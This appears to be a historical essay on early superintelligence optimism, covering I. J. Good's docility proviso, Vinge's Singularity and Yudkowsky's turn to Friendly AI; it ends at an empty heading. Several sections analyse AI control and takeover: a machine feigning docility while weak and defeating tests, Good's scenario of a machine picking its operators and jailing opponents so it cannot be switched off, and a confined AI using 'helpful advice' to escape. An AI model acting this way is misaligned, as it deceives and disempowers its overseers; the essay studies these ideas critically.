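# Superintelligence Optimism before Friendly AI, from I. J. Good's Docility Condition to the Singularitarians

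## What the early optimists expected, and what they required

Superintelligence optimism is the expectation that creating machines far more intelligent than people will turn out well, possibly better than anything that has happened so far. Several mathematicians, roboticists and technology enthusiasts held some version of it between 1959 and about 2000. They agreed that people could build such machines, probably within a lifetime, but disagreed about what, if anything, people had to do first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, was one of the most confident of them. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that nobody could expect a good outcome unless an AI's builders had designed it to benefit people. He called that property Friendliness, and an AI that has it Friendly AI.

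### The basic terms

The oldest definition comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because the machine must also outdo the best chemists, the best lawyers and everyone else at their own intellectual work. Later writers mostly call such a machine a superintelligence.

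Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. For example, a machine might design a successor twice as good at designing computers, and the successor might then do the same in half the time.

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that is already more intelligent than people. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed starting instead with a seed AI, which begins below human level and can redesign itself into something smarter. For example, it might start as a mediocre programmer and rewrite its own code until it programs better than the people who wrote it.

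Neither kind of machine is certain to keep improving without limit. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky described self-improvement with three quantities: the AI's intelligence, the efficiency of its code and the computing power it runs on. With computing power fixed, a smarter AI writes more efficient code, and more efficient code makes the AI smarter. The outcome depends on how much each round adds. Suppose the first rewrite adds 10 units of ability and every later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) then add up to 20 units, and the AI stalls. If every round adds at least as much as the last, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky called the level at which the gains begin to sustain themselves the Transcend Point.

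The philosopher Max More was sure that AI would reach human level at some point, but he doubted that drastically superhuman thinkers would follow at once. Yudkowsky conceded that More could be right. He guessed, though, that an AI would stall earlier, when it could tune its existing parts but not yet design new ones, and that once it got past this obstacle it would move quickly through human level. If a seed AI did stall at human level, he expected the delay to last ten years at most. He had no experiments to support these guesses, and he subtitled the page "A Series of Educated Guesses".

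The Singularity is a broader idea than the intelligence explosion. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word for the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He argued that forecasts made before that event, such as an economist's prediction of the next decade's wages, would no longer be reliable after it. Vinge quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who remembered John von Neumann talking in the 1950s about accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history. But Vinge thought von Neumann still meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential. That intellect might be an AI, but large computer networks might also "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. An intelligence explosion is therefore one way to reach the Singularity,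 and the one most of the optimists had in mind.

Yudkowsky added a second sense of "Singularity" in *The Plan to Singularity*. As a goal, he wrote, the Singularity is the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He did not specify that the mind must also want to prevent catastrophe, evidently because in 1999 he did not think this needed mentioning.

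### The people

Good (1916–2009) came to the subject from wartime codebreaking. On 27 May 1941 he arrived at Hut Eight at Bletchley Park, where the British attacked German naval ciphers, according to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*. He was the main statistician there under Alan Turing (IEEE Computer Society, *Irving John (Jack) Good*). In his 1965 paper, he mostly tries to explain human thought through a theory of groups of nerve cells, and he writes little about how ultraintelligent machines would affect the world. His best-known remark on that subject includes the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

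Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983 as his first attempt at the Singularity in print. He presented his 1993 essay, which describes a future that nobody can see into, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, hence the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. But he wrote in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) that the best robots of the time cost as much as a house and had only the intelligence of an insect.

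The extropians were a movement of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life, and most had libertarian politics. Their magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988 and their email list started in 1991, according to *Extropy Institute information*, a notice by the institute's president, More (1997). The notice also lists centralised, coercive government and the inevitability of death among the dogmas to challenge. The Observer (1995) found a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, mostly American. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). The email list mattered more, because members argued with one another there in public. In September 1998, for instance, they debated whether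 Vinge was right about prediction, and Finney (1998) answered that even ants can predict some of what humans do.

Yudkowsky joined that argument as a teenager. In November 1996 he sent the list a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announcing two web pages that he thought "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". He later traced his interest to a sentence by Vinge that he read in a library copy of *True Names* a few months before he published *Staring into the Singularity*. By 2000 he was writing for the people he called singularitarians, who wanted the Singularity and worked to bring it about. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July of that year.

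### Two kinds of optimism and three questions

Unconditional optimism is the view that superintelligence will turn out well whatever its makers do about its goals. Conditional optimism is the view that it will turn out well only if a stated requirement is met first. The labels fit particular texts better than they fit people, since Yudkowsky moved from one view to the other within about five years.

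To place an author, it helps to ask what good outcome the author expected, what had to be true for it to happen, and whether the builders, the machine, or the nature of intelligence itself was to make it true.

In the earliest text, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine could design a better machine. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he offered no method for doing so. He was also less clear about who was responsible for the outcome. Presumably the people who build the machines must give them their aim, but he also made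 the result depend on what the machines do afterwards.

The two kinds of optimism differ over who or what makes the condition true. An unconditional optimist may well believe that superintelligence will go well only if something is true, such as that greater intelligence brings better goals. But if this is a fact about intelligence, it holds without anyone's help, and the builders can concentrate on making the machine smarter. An author who thinks that a machine will pursue whatever aim it starts with has to ask much more of the builders, even though both authors might describe the same happy future in the same words.

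### Arrival, goodness and goodness for humans

"Optimism" about superintelligence can mean believing that it will arrive, that it will be good, or that it will be good for humans, and a person can hold one of these beliefs and doubt the next.

Vinge was optimistic mainly that the Singularity would arrive. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had made a bolder prediction, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because any country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else did it first. Despite what he called his "rampant technological optimism", he said that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away. He counted the physical extinction of the human race among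 the possible results, and he was not sure that it was the worst of them.

In 1999 Yudkowsky was less sure than Vinge that the Singularity would arrive, but more sure that people should want it. He thought a war fought with nanotechnology, machinery built atom by atom, might sterilise the Earth before anyone finished an AI. He set a target of 2010 for a seed AI in order to finish before such a war, and said plainly that 2010 was not the most likely date.

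The difference between what is good and what is good for humans is easier to miss, because most people assume that a good future has people in it. Yudkowsky assumed this at first. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled having been sure that "the Powers" (superintelligences) would be ethical, which he took to mean that he would survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he still believed they would be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their taking people apart for spare atoms, since efficiency might require it. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and he continued to support the Singularity.

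He made a finer distinction in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), where he said that a superintelligent mind would probably also be super-ethical, but that it was unknown whether its ethics would look like kindness and love. He added that perhaps, if superintelligences did break humanity up for atoms, they would be right to do so, and people clever enough to follow the reasoning would agree. This position is odd but coherent if there is an objective morality, one that holds whatever anyone wants, and human beings have no special place in it. The claim that "the Powers will be ethical" therefore didn't promise that humans would be safe.

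Superintelligence could also arrive and make little difference to people. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave two such cases a moderate probability each. In one, the superintelligences find a way out of this universe and leave humanity where it was, perhaps with a few artefacts. In the other, a superintelligence becomes certain that no goal has any value and stops. Nobody dies in either case, but people do not get the cures or the end of poverty they had hoped for.

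By 2001, Yudkowsky had made benefit to humans part of his definition of success. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, however far it later improves. An AI that was ethical in a sense no human would welcome could have met his hopes of 1998, but it would not obviously meet this definition.

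### Main texts, 1959 to 2003

Some of these texts changed after they first appeared. *The Singularitarian Principles* is dated 1 January 2000, but the surviving version is a revision from April 2001, so its remarks on Friendly AI are weak evidence of what Yudkowsky thought at the start of 2000. He also last modified the surviving version of *The Plan to Singularity* in April 2001, and it includes a note that much of it had become obsolete.

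- **1959:** Good, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*.
- **1965:** Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The ideas are a little older: in a footnote that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good traced the paper to talks of October 1962 and January 1963 and dated the final version to May 1964.
- **January 1983:** Vinge, "First Word", in *Omni*.
- **1988:** Moravec, *Mind Children*.
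- **March 1993:** Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
- **November 1996:** Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity*.
- **1998:** Yudkowsky, *Singularity Analysis*, which draws on his longer design study *Coding a Transhuman AI*; in September, Yudkowsky, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*.
- **1999:** Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*.
- **January 2000:** Yudkowsky, *The Singularitarian Principles*.
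- **April 2000:** Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired*.
- **June 2001:** Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute published.
- **2003:** Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

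## Good's condition that the machine be docile

Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He did not explain what threatened human survival. Later in the paper he added that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve social problems that "microbes and men" had created, but he named no particular problem. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat supplies his own list of threats: the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Good probably had something similar in mind, since he later connected his opening sentence with the Cold War.

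Good therefore thought that people were in danger without the machine, but he also saw that it might endanger them. He expressed this concern in half a sentence, the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

### The argument for an explosion

The docility condition comes at the end of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which the first ultraintelligent machine designs better machines than people can, and those machines design better ones again. The last step does not follow automatically, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. One can answer that people designed the first machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on it. This answer works if people built the first machine through skill, but it is weaker if they copied the structure of the brain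 without understanding it, which Good had considered possible in 1959.

A machine that can design a better one may not be willing to. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. An intelligence explosion could then still happen, but a machine that refuses its makers' request and upgrades itself instead is hardly docile. Good's argument for an explosion does not depend on the machine being obedient.

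### With and without the proviso

Good attached the docility condition to the conclusion he drew from the intelligence explosion, that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The machine leads to better machines whether or not it is docile, but people can stop inventing only if it is. Otherwise they need at least one more invention, a way of controlling the machine, and they have to find it without the machine's help and perhaps against its opposition.

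Without the proviso, Good's conditional optimism becomes unconditional. The sentence then means that the explosion alone is enough and that people have nothing left to do once they have built the machine. Many readers know only this shortened version. An online collection of quotations from Good puts a full stop after "ever make", and Barrat observes that writers almost always leave out the second half of the sentence. Vinge kept that half in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay.

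Good was partly to blame, because in the conclusions of his own paper he repeated that the machine would be the last invention people need make, citing the intelligence explosion, but left out the proviso that it be docile. Perhaps he took it for granted. When he did state the proviso, he immediately added that it was curious how seldom people made "this point" outside science fiction. It isn't clear which point he meant, but it was probably not control, because he went on to complain about highly intelligent people who overlook the explosion. The proviso may have been something of an aside for him, although it is the condition that matters most to later readers.

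### Obedience and disclosure

"Docile" usually means submissive, but it comes from a Latin word for "easily taught", and Good discussed how the machine would be taught. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He also wanted it to handle ordinary language well, so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor, as a machine would be doing if it told people how to control it.

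The proviso requires the machine to obey people, at least enough to answer when they ask and to accept whatever control they then impose. The machine must also give them an answer that is true and that they can use. Finding the method of control is the machine's job. This makes some sense, because working out how to control a machine is an intellectual activity, and by Good's definition an ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any human. But that does not guarantee that the machine will find a method. If none exists, a docile machine can only tell people so, which would at least be a good reason not to let it design a successor.

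Another difficulty is that Good's condition covers only the first ultraintelligent machine, which must tell people how to keep itself under control. The intelligence explosion would soon produce far more intelligent machines, and Good did not say who would control them. Perhaps the same method would work on every successor, or perhaps the first machine would control the others on people's behalf. Good needed something like this to be true, but he did not argue for it.

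Good had already predicted, in a 1962 book chapter that Barrat quotes, that intelligent machines would have to give useful political and economic advice to compensate for the problems caused by their own existence. He expected overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. A machine's advice about how to control it is harder to check than its advice about unemployment, which an economist could compare with what happened to jobs.

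### The circularity

Set out in full, the difficulty looks like this:

1. People will be safe with an ultraintelligent machine only if they can control it.
2. People do not know how to control such a machine. If they did, they would not need the machine to tell them.
3. They must therefore learn the method from the machine.
4. The machine will give them a true answer, and let them act on it, only if it is already docile.
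5. The method cannot have made the machine docile, because nobody has the method yet.

Something else must therefore make the machine docile beforehand, and Good did not say what. If "docile" means "under control", the proviso is strictly circular, because people would already need to control the machine before it could tell them how to control it.

One could deny the first premise. A machine might benefit people because it wants to, whether or not they can control it. Yudkowsky later took this view when he rejected control as the model for Friendly AI. But Good wrote about control, so the best reply on his behalf keeps the first premise and distinguishes docility from control.

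On this reply, the machine needs only enough docility at the start to answer one question honestly. People can then use the answer to gain much stronger and more lasting control. For example, a shop owner might ask an honest cashier how a cashier could steal from the till, and use the answer to set up checks that would also catch a dishonest one. The owner can do this without a theory of honesty, as long as one cashier happens to be honest. Likewise, builders might produce the initial docility by the ordinary training that Good described, without knowing how to make it last.

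Whether a modest beginning is enough depends on what happens over many generations of machines. Suppose each machine designs its successor and has a 99% chance of passing on its docility. After 100 generations, the chance that every machine has been docile is only about 37% (0.99^100). Now suppose each docile machine also improves the method, so that the risk of failure halves each generation, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% and so on. The total risk then stays below 2% however many generations follow. These numbers are invented, but they show that the method of control has to keep improving, because even a small risk adds up over many generations if it stays constant.

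### Three imperfectly docile machines

A machine might obey without being able to explain how it does so. In 1959 Good described a human version of this case. One of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school was exceptionally intelligent but could not put into words how he swam. Good thought that, in humans, the main difference between understanding something and merely behaving correctly was the ability to verbalise. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a large artificial neural network, which would learn a great deal that its builders had never spelled out. Such a machine could well obey without anyone, including the machine, being able to tell what its obedience depended on.

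This machine fails Good's test, but it is not very dangerous as long as it stays the same. People can tell it to stop and forbid it to design a successor, but they cannot predict whether an altered version would also obey them. Its modest docility does not lead to a stronger kind, and people would be wise to leave the machine as it is.

A machine could accurately describe how to control it and then refuse to cooperate. If people can apply the method without the machine's consent, for instance by building it into a second machine before they switch that one on, the description alone may be enough for control. The fourth premise of the circularity is therefore a little too strong, since a disobedient machine might still tell the truth.

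People would have few grounds for believing what the machine told them about how to control it. A machine that ignores instructions needs some other reason to be honest, such as what Vinge cites as Good's Meta-Golden Rule, which is to treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Even if the machine is honest about the method, it knows the method's weak points at least as well as the people trying to use it.

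A machine that is docile only while it is weak is the hardest of the three cases for Good's proviso. People have an obvious hold over a weak machine because they can switch it off. In 1951 Alan Turing mentioned that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, in a passage that the AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019).

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) returned to the subject and called for an association to deal with the dangers. A passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the forum Less Wrong, shows that by then Good did not trust the power switch as a safeguard. He wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men on good pay who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents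 ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. In this scenario, the machine starts out only giving advice, including staffing advice that sounds sensible, but eventually nobody can turn it off. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, as they should with politicians.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more sudden version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Wilks objects that Bostrom never explains where an AI's hostile values would come from, and suggests that a superintelligence might instead regard humanity much as religious people regard their creator. The objection has some force against anyone who predicts that machines will turn on people. It does less to support Good's proviso, because anyone who relies on docility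 needs a reason to think it will last, and a lack of reasons to expect hostility doesn't quite provide one. The religious comparison is weaker still, because believers generally think their creator is far more powerful than they are, whereas the machine would know that its creators were not.

Good's statistical work shows why a machine whose docility will not last is so hard to detect. He measured the weight of evidence for one hypothesis over another as the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's probability under the first and its probability under the second. While it is weak, a machine cooperates whether or not its docility will last. If cooperation is certain in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so even a thousand successful tests provide no evidence about which kind of machine it is.

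Tests do help if a weak machine is bad at pretending. If a machine with only temporary docility reveals this in one test out of ten on average, and the tests are independent, each clean test multiplies the odds in favour of lasting docility by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Twenty clean tests multiply them by about 8. So people should run their tests and ask their question about control while the machine is still too limited to deceive them. But a machine that limited may also be too limited to know the answer. The reply to the circularity works only if there is a stage at which a machine is clever enough to find a method of control but not yet clever enough to fake docility. An ultraintelligent machine, which can outdo every human at every intellectual task, has presumably passed that stage.

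### The price of the machine

Good expected any such stage to be short, partly for economic reasons. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. If that estimate is roughly right, a sensible buyer would skip the ordinary machine, and people would get almost no practice controlling machines of about their own intelligence before they had to control one far beyond it.

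In his 1959 paper, based on a lecture at IBM the previous December, Good had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to a critical size, and that the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would then be very short. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, because this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This proposal is the nearest thing to a practical safety measure in either paper. He was too pessimistic about the transition, since AI programs became useful long before any of them was ultraintelligent, and people have had decades to get used to them.

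Good also tried to work out what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He doubted anybody would spend more than a "millikeynes" (£100 million) to build it. On these figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would cover the cost.

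But Good added that the sign of the machine's value was uncertain. Suppose a docile machine is worth plus one megakeynes and any other ultraintelligent machine minus one. If q is the probability that the machine is docile, its expected value is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, which is negative whenever q is less than a half. The machine's enormous possible value is therefore a reason to build it only for someone who already has good grounds to expect it to be docile.

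Good might not have accepted minus one for the bad case. In the 1970 paper, as lukeprog quotes it, he considered a world where people had died out and only unconscious machines remained. He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero, and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. If failure has a utility of zero, the gamble is worth taking at almost any odds. Most people would reply that failure would also destroy the future humanity would have had without the machine. Good's opening sentence may explain why he did not count this loss, since he thought in 1965 that humanity might not have much of a future without the machine.

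### Giving the machine an aim

In 1959, before he proposed docility, Good asked that the machines have the aim of serving human beings, in the hope of Utopia rather than extermination. That condition differs from docility because a docile machine does whatever its owners tell it, whoever they are, while a machine that aims to serve human beings might act for people without waiting for instructions and might refuse an order to harm them.

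The builders also have to supply the machine's aim, so they cannot leave the problem for the machine to solve. They have to know how to give a machine an aim and what "serving human beings" means, and Good explained neither. He came closest in his remarks on learning, where he suggested that an automaton might "reward" itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, as a child enjoys understanding things. He treated the importance of understanding as something for the designer to set. This is a way to make a machine curious, but it would not necessarily make it care about people.

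The docility condition of 1965 looks easier to meet, because people can ask the machine for whatever they don't know. But it is circular, since the machine must already be docile before people can rely on it to tell them how to control it. Good seems to have moved partly back towards his first idea by 1970, when he advised people to watch the machines' motivation. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

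### From survival to extinction

Good took a darker view in 1998, in a short autobiography that is known only through Barrat. He wrote it playfully, in the third person, when he received the Computer Pioneer Award of the IEEE Computer Society, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After his death, his long-time assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. In the passage that Barrat prints, Good recalled the first sentence of his 1965 paper, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compared people to lemmings.

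Good's point was about the countries building the machines, and he did not say that docility was impossible. Presumably he meant that a country that stops to make sure its machine is docile risks losing to one that does not. In 1965 he had wanted the machine early, but by 1998 he was worried about the race to build it.

Barrat calls the note a U-turn and takes it to mean that Good believed the intelligence explosion would end badly. This slightly overstates the passage Barrat quotes, in which Good only "suspects" it. Extinction was also not a new thought for Good, who had written about extermination in 1959 and about the human race becoming redundant in 1965. He seems instead to have lost confidence that people would take the trouble to meet any condition at all.

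### Asking AI for help with AI

Good's idea of getting the answer from the machine has nevertheless lasted. He proposed a broader version in 1982, in a passage that lukeprog quotes. Philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, he wrote, so one approach to designing an ethical machine might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them. In July 2023 the AI company OpenAI announced a more cautious plan. It wanted to build an AI about as capable as a human researcher and use it to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning how to make it do what people intend. (OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024.) Much as in Good's proposal, people would depend on a machine for the means of controlling more powerful machines, and would need some reason to trust its work before they had those means. But OpenAI intended to ask for help before the machine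 was ultraintelligent, and to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods detected them. The plan puts the modest-docility reply into practice, and it depends on human-level AI being capable enough to do the research but not capable enough to mislead the people who check it.

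## Vinge: a future that cannot be predicted

Good hoped that a docile machine would tell people what they needed to know. Vernor Vinge doubted that people could imagine what such a machine would do, a difficulty he had run into as a fiction writer. In the 1960s he tried to sell a story about a human with computer-enhanced intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge did publish a story about a chimpanzee with the same enhancement, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966).

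He generalized the difficulty in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a 1987 collection of his stories. In a passage that Yudkowsky (2001) quotes in *Re: What is the singularity?*, Vinge recalled that a straightforward extrapolation of technology had left him "precipitated over an abyss". He wrote that anyone who imagines minds greater than human ones faces the same problem. He expected that once people created such minds, history would reach a singularity, where "extrapolation breaks down" and people need new models.

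Vinge took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In physics, the known laws stop working at a singularity, such as the centre of a black hole. In a much later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled first using the word to describe an unpredictable future at an AI conference in 1982. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, although some of his readers drew graphs in which computing power or population did.

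### Why forecasts fail

Vinge claimed that people cannot foresee what superhuman minds will do and would not understand it even if somebody explained it to them. In the Lightspeed interview, he illustrated the difference by saying that Mark Twain would be surprised by the twenty-first century but would understand it within a day or two, while a goldfish never would, however patiently someone explained it. Earlier inventions surprised people but could be understood, as the present could be by Twain. Vinge thought that people would be as unable to understand superhuman intelligence as the goldfish is to understand the present.

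His 1993 paper supports this with a comparison with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run such simulations much faster still, so Vinge expected developments once thought to be a million years away to happen in the next century.

Speed alone would not make the results unintelligible, though. Vinge called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even in a thousand years of fast thinking. "Strong superhumanity" would be as different from human intelligence as human intelligence is from a dog's. He thought the future depended on the strong form, although most speculation dealt with the weak one.

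Vinge's argument leaves room for some predictions about the future. A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, because the beginner knows the grandmaster's goal. The argument therefore applies most strongly to the methods of superhuman minds, and it applies to the results only if their goals are also unknown.

### Four routes and thirty years

Vinge considered four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that superhuman intelligence would arrive. But all except biology depend largely on better hardware, so those three could fail together.

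Vinge based his forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He also expected that developing the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Nobody knew how far away that was. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which might leave computers ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a gap of three orders (a factor of 1,000) would close in about 15 years and a gap of ten orders in about 50.

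Vinge thought that with the larger gap, the Singularity might never happen. Hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work, leaving people with very powerful computers. He wrote that this would probably look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

### The argument that nobody can prevent it

Vinge argued that the Singularity will happen if it can. His reasoning has roughly these steps:

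1. Technology can produce superhuman intelligence.
2. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
3. People compete, so some of them will pursue that advantage even if they fear where it leads.
4. A law or custom against an advance will not stop everyone. It only ensures that somebody else gets the advance first.
5. People will therefore keep advancing until superhuman intelligence exists.

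This argument relies mostly on competition, which is less reliable than Vinge suggests. He claimed that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was deadly afraid of it. But if governments believed that the final step would kill everyone, none of them would gain by taking it first, and each could refrain as long as the others did.

The argument works better for the earlier steps, because a country that gives up better factory software or missile guidance loses something at once, and nobody can say which step is the last one before the Singularity. Vinge expected that it might surprise even the researchers, who would think they were only "tweaking some parameters".

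The fourth step also depends on how easily governments can detect the work. They could probably police a few large laboratories, but not thousands of small teams with ordinary computers. An imperfect ban might still delay the Singularity by decades. Such a delay would make Vinge's timetable wrong, but it would not refute his argument, which was only that people could not prevent the Singularity.

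Vinge was not certain that the Singularity would happen either. In September 1998 he ranked possible futures by likelihood in a message to the extropians' list, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998). The most likely was a "very hard takeoff", an extremely fast transition, through a network of many small processors. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Vinge therefore thought the Singularity was inevitable only if it was technically possible, in which case nobody's decision would stop it.

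### Extinction, confinement and rules

Despite this confidence, Vinge thought the era after the Singularity could be "pretty bad". He got his idea of a fate worse than extinction from the way people treat animals. Superhuman minds would still have uses for components of about human intelligence, which might be the closest thing to human beings left. Some of these might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital.

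Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and he thought confinement could not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would also happen to set them free.

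The example is awkward for Good, who wanted to ask the machine for the advice that people would be least able to check. It does not quite show that confinement must fail. A prisoner with little information may learn nothing new in ten years of thinking, and advice cannot free the prisoner until somebody follows it. But people have little reason to build a machine whose advice they never follow, so in practice its owners would be under pressure to follow it despite the risk.

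Another method was to build rules of conduct into the machine, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge found the idea attractive, since a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities could satisfy every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left for other things. But he again objected that competition would favor more dangerous machines, because he thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable. By this argument, a safe machine might still be possible, but it would lose to unsafe ones unless its makers found rules that barely reduced its capability or some way to restrain their competitors.

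If neither confinement nor rules work, people depend on the machine's kindness. Vinge hoped that Good's Meta-Golden Rule might lead it to treat its inferiors well, but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. People who follow the ordinary golden rule can expect something in return, since neighbours can help or hurt each other. An inferior has much less to offer, and Vinge found it hard to say what the superior would gain. One possible reason to follow the rule is that every mind may eventually meet a greater one, and would like kindness to be the custom by then. But the greater mind has no obvious reason to care how the lesser one treated its inferiors.

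Vinge credited the rule to Good from memory. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a copy of the paper with its notes, he asked for help finding the source, which he clearly recalled hearing about sometime in the 1960s. He thought people's ability to follow the rule might indicate how plausible such kindness is in this universe. The way people treat animals is not very encouraging evidence. He dropped the rule from the magazine version, *Technological Singularity*.

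### Making people smarter instead

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more intelligent, would be a safer route. He thought it was probably easier than building an AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced the human brain. Much of this work was already under way, though no one called it intelligence amplification. His suggestions included letting teams of humans and computers play in chess tournaments and developing direct links to the brain, where even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims.

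People with amplified intelligence would take part in the Singularity and need not be left behind. Vinge remembered a friend in robotics who objected that the future would be intelligible to someone riding the curve of increasing intelligence, and who added, "And I intend to ride that curve."

But Vinge concluded that he could not call intelligence amplification clearly safer. One of his reviewers pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite". It would also give more power to people who have inherited a habit of treating competition as deadly. A mind built from nothing might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He said only that people should consider amplification projects and that these might provide more options.

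Vinge was troubled even by the best outcome, in which people would become their own successors, treat those who stayed unaltered kindly, and live as long as the universe lasts. He thought that a mind that never grows would eventually resemble a repeating loop of tape, while one that keeps growing may lose its connection to the person it was. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview in *Wired*, he compared a person to a thimbleful of indigo dye, which colours a bathtub and is still faintly visible in a swimming pool, but is eventually poured into the Atlantic. Vinge thought the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil.

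### The debate of 1998

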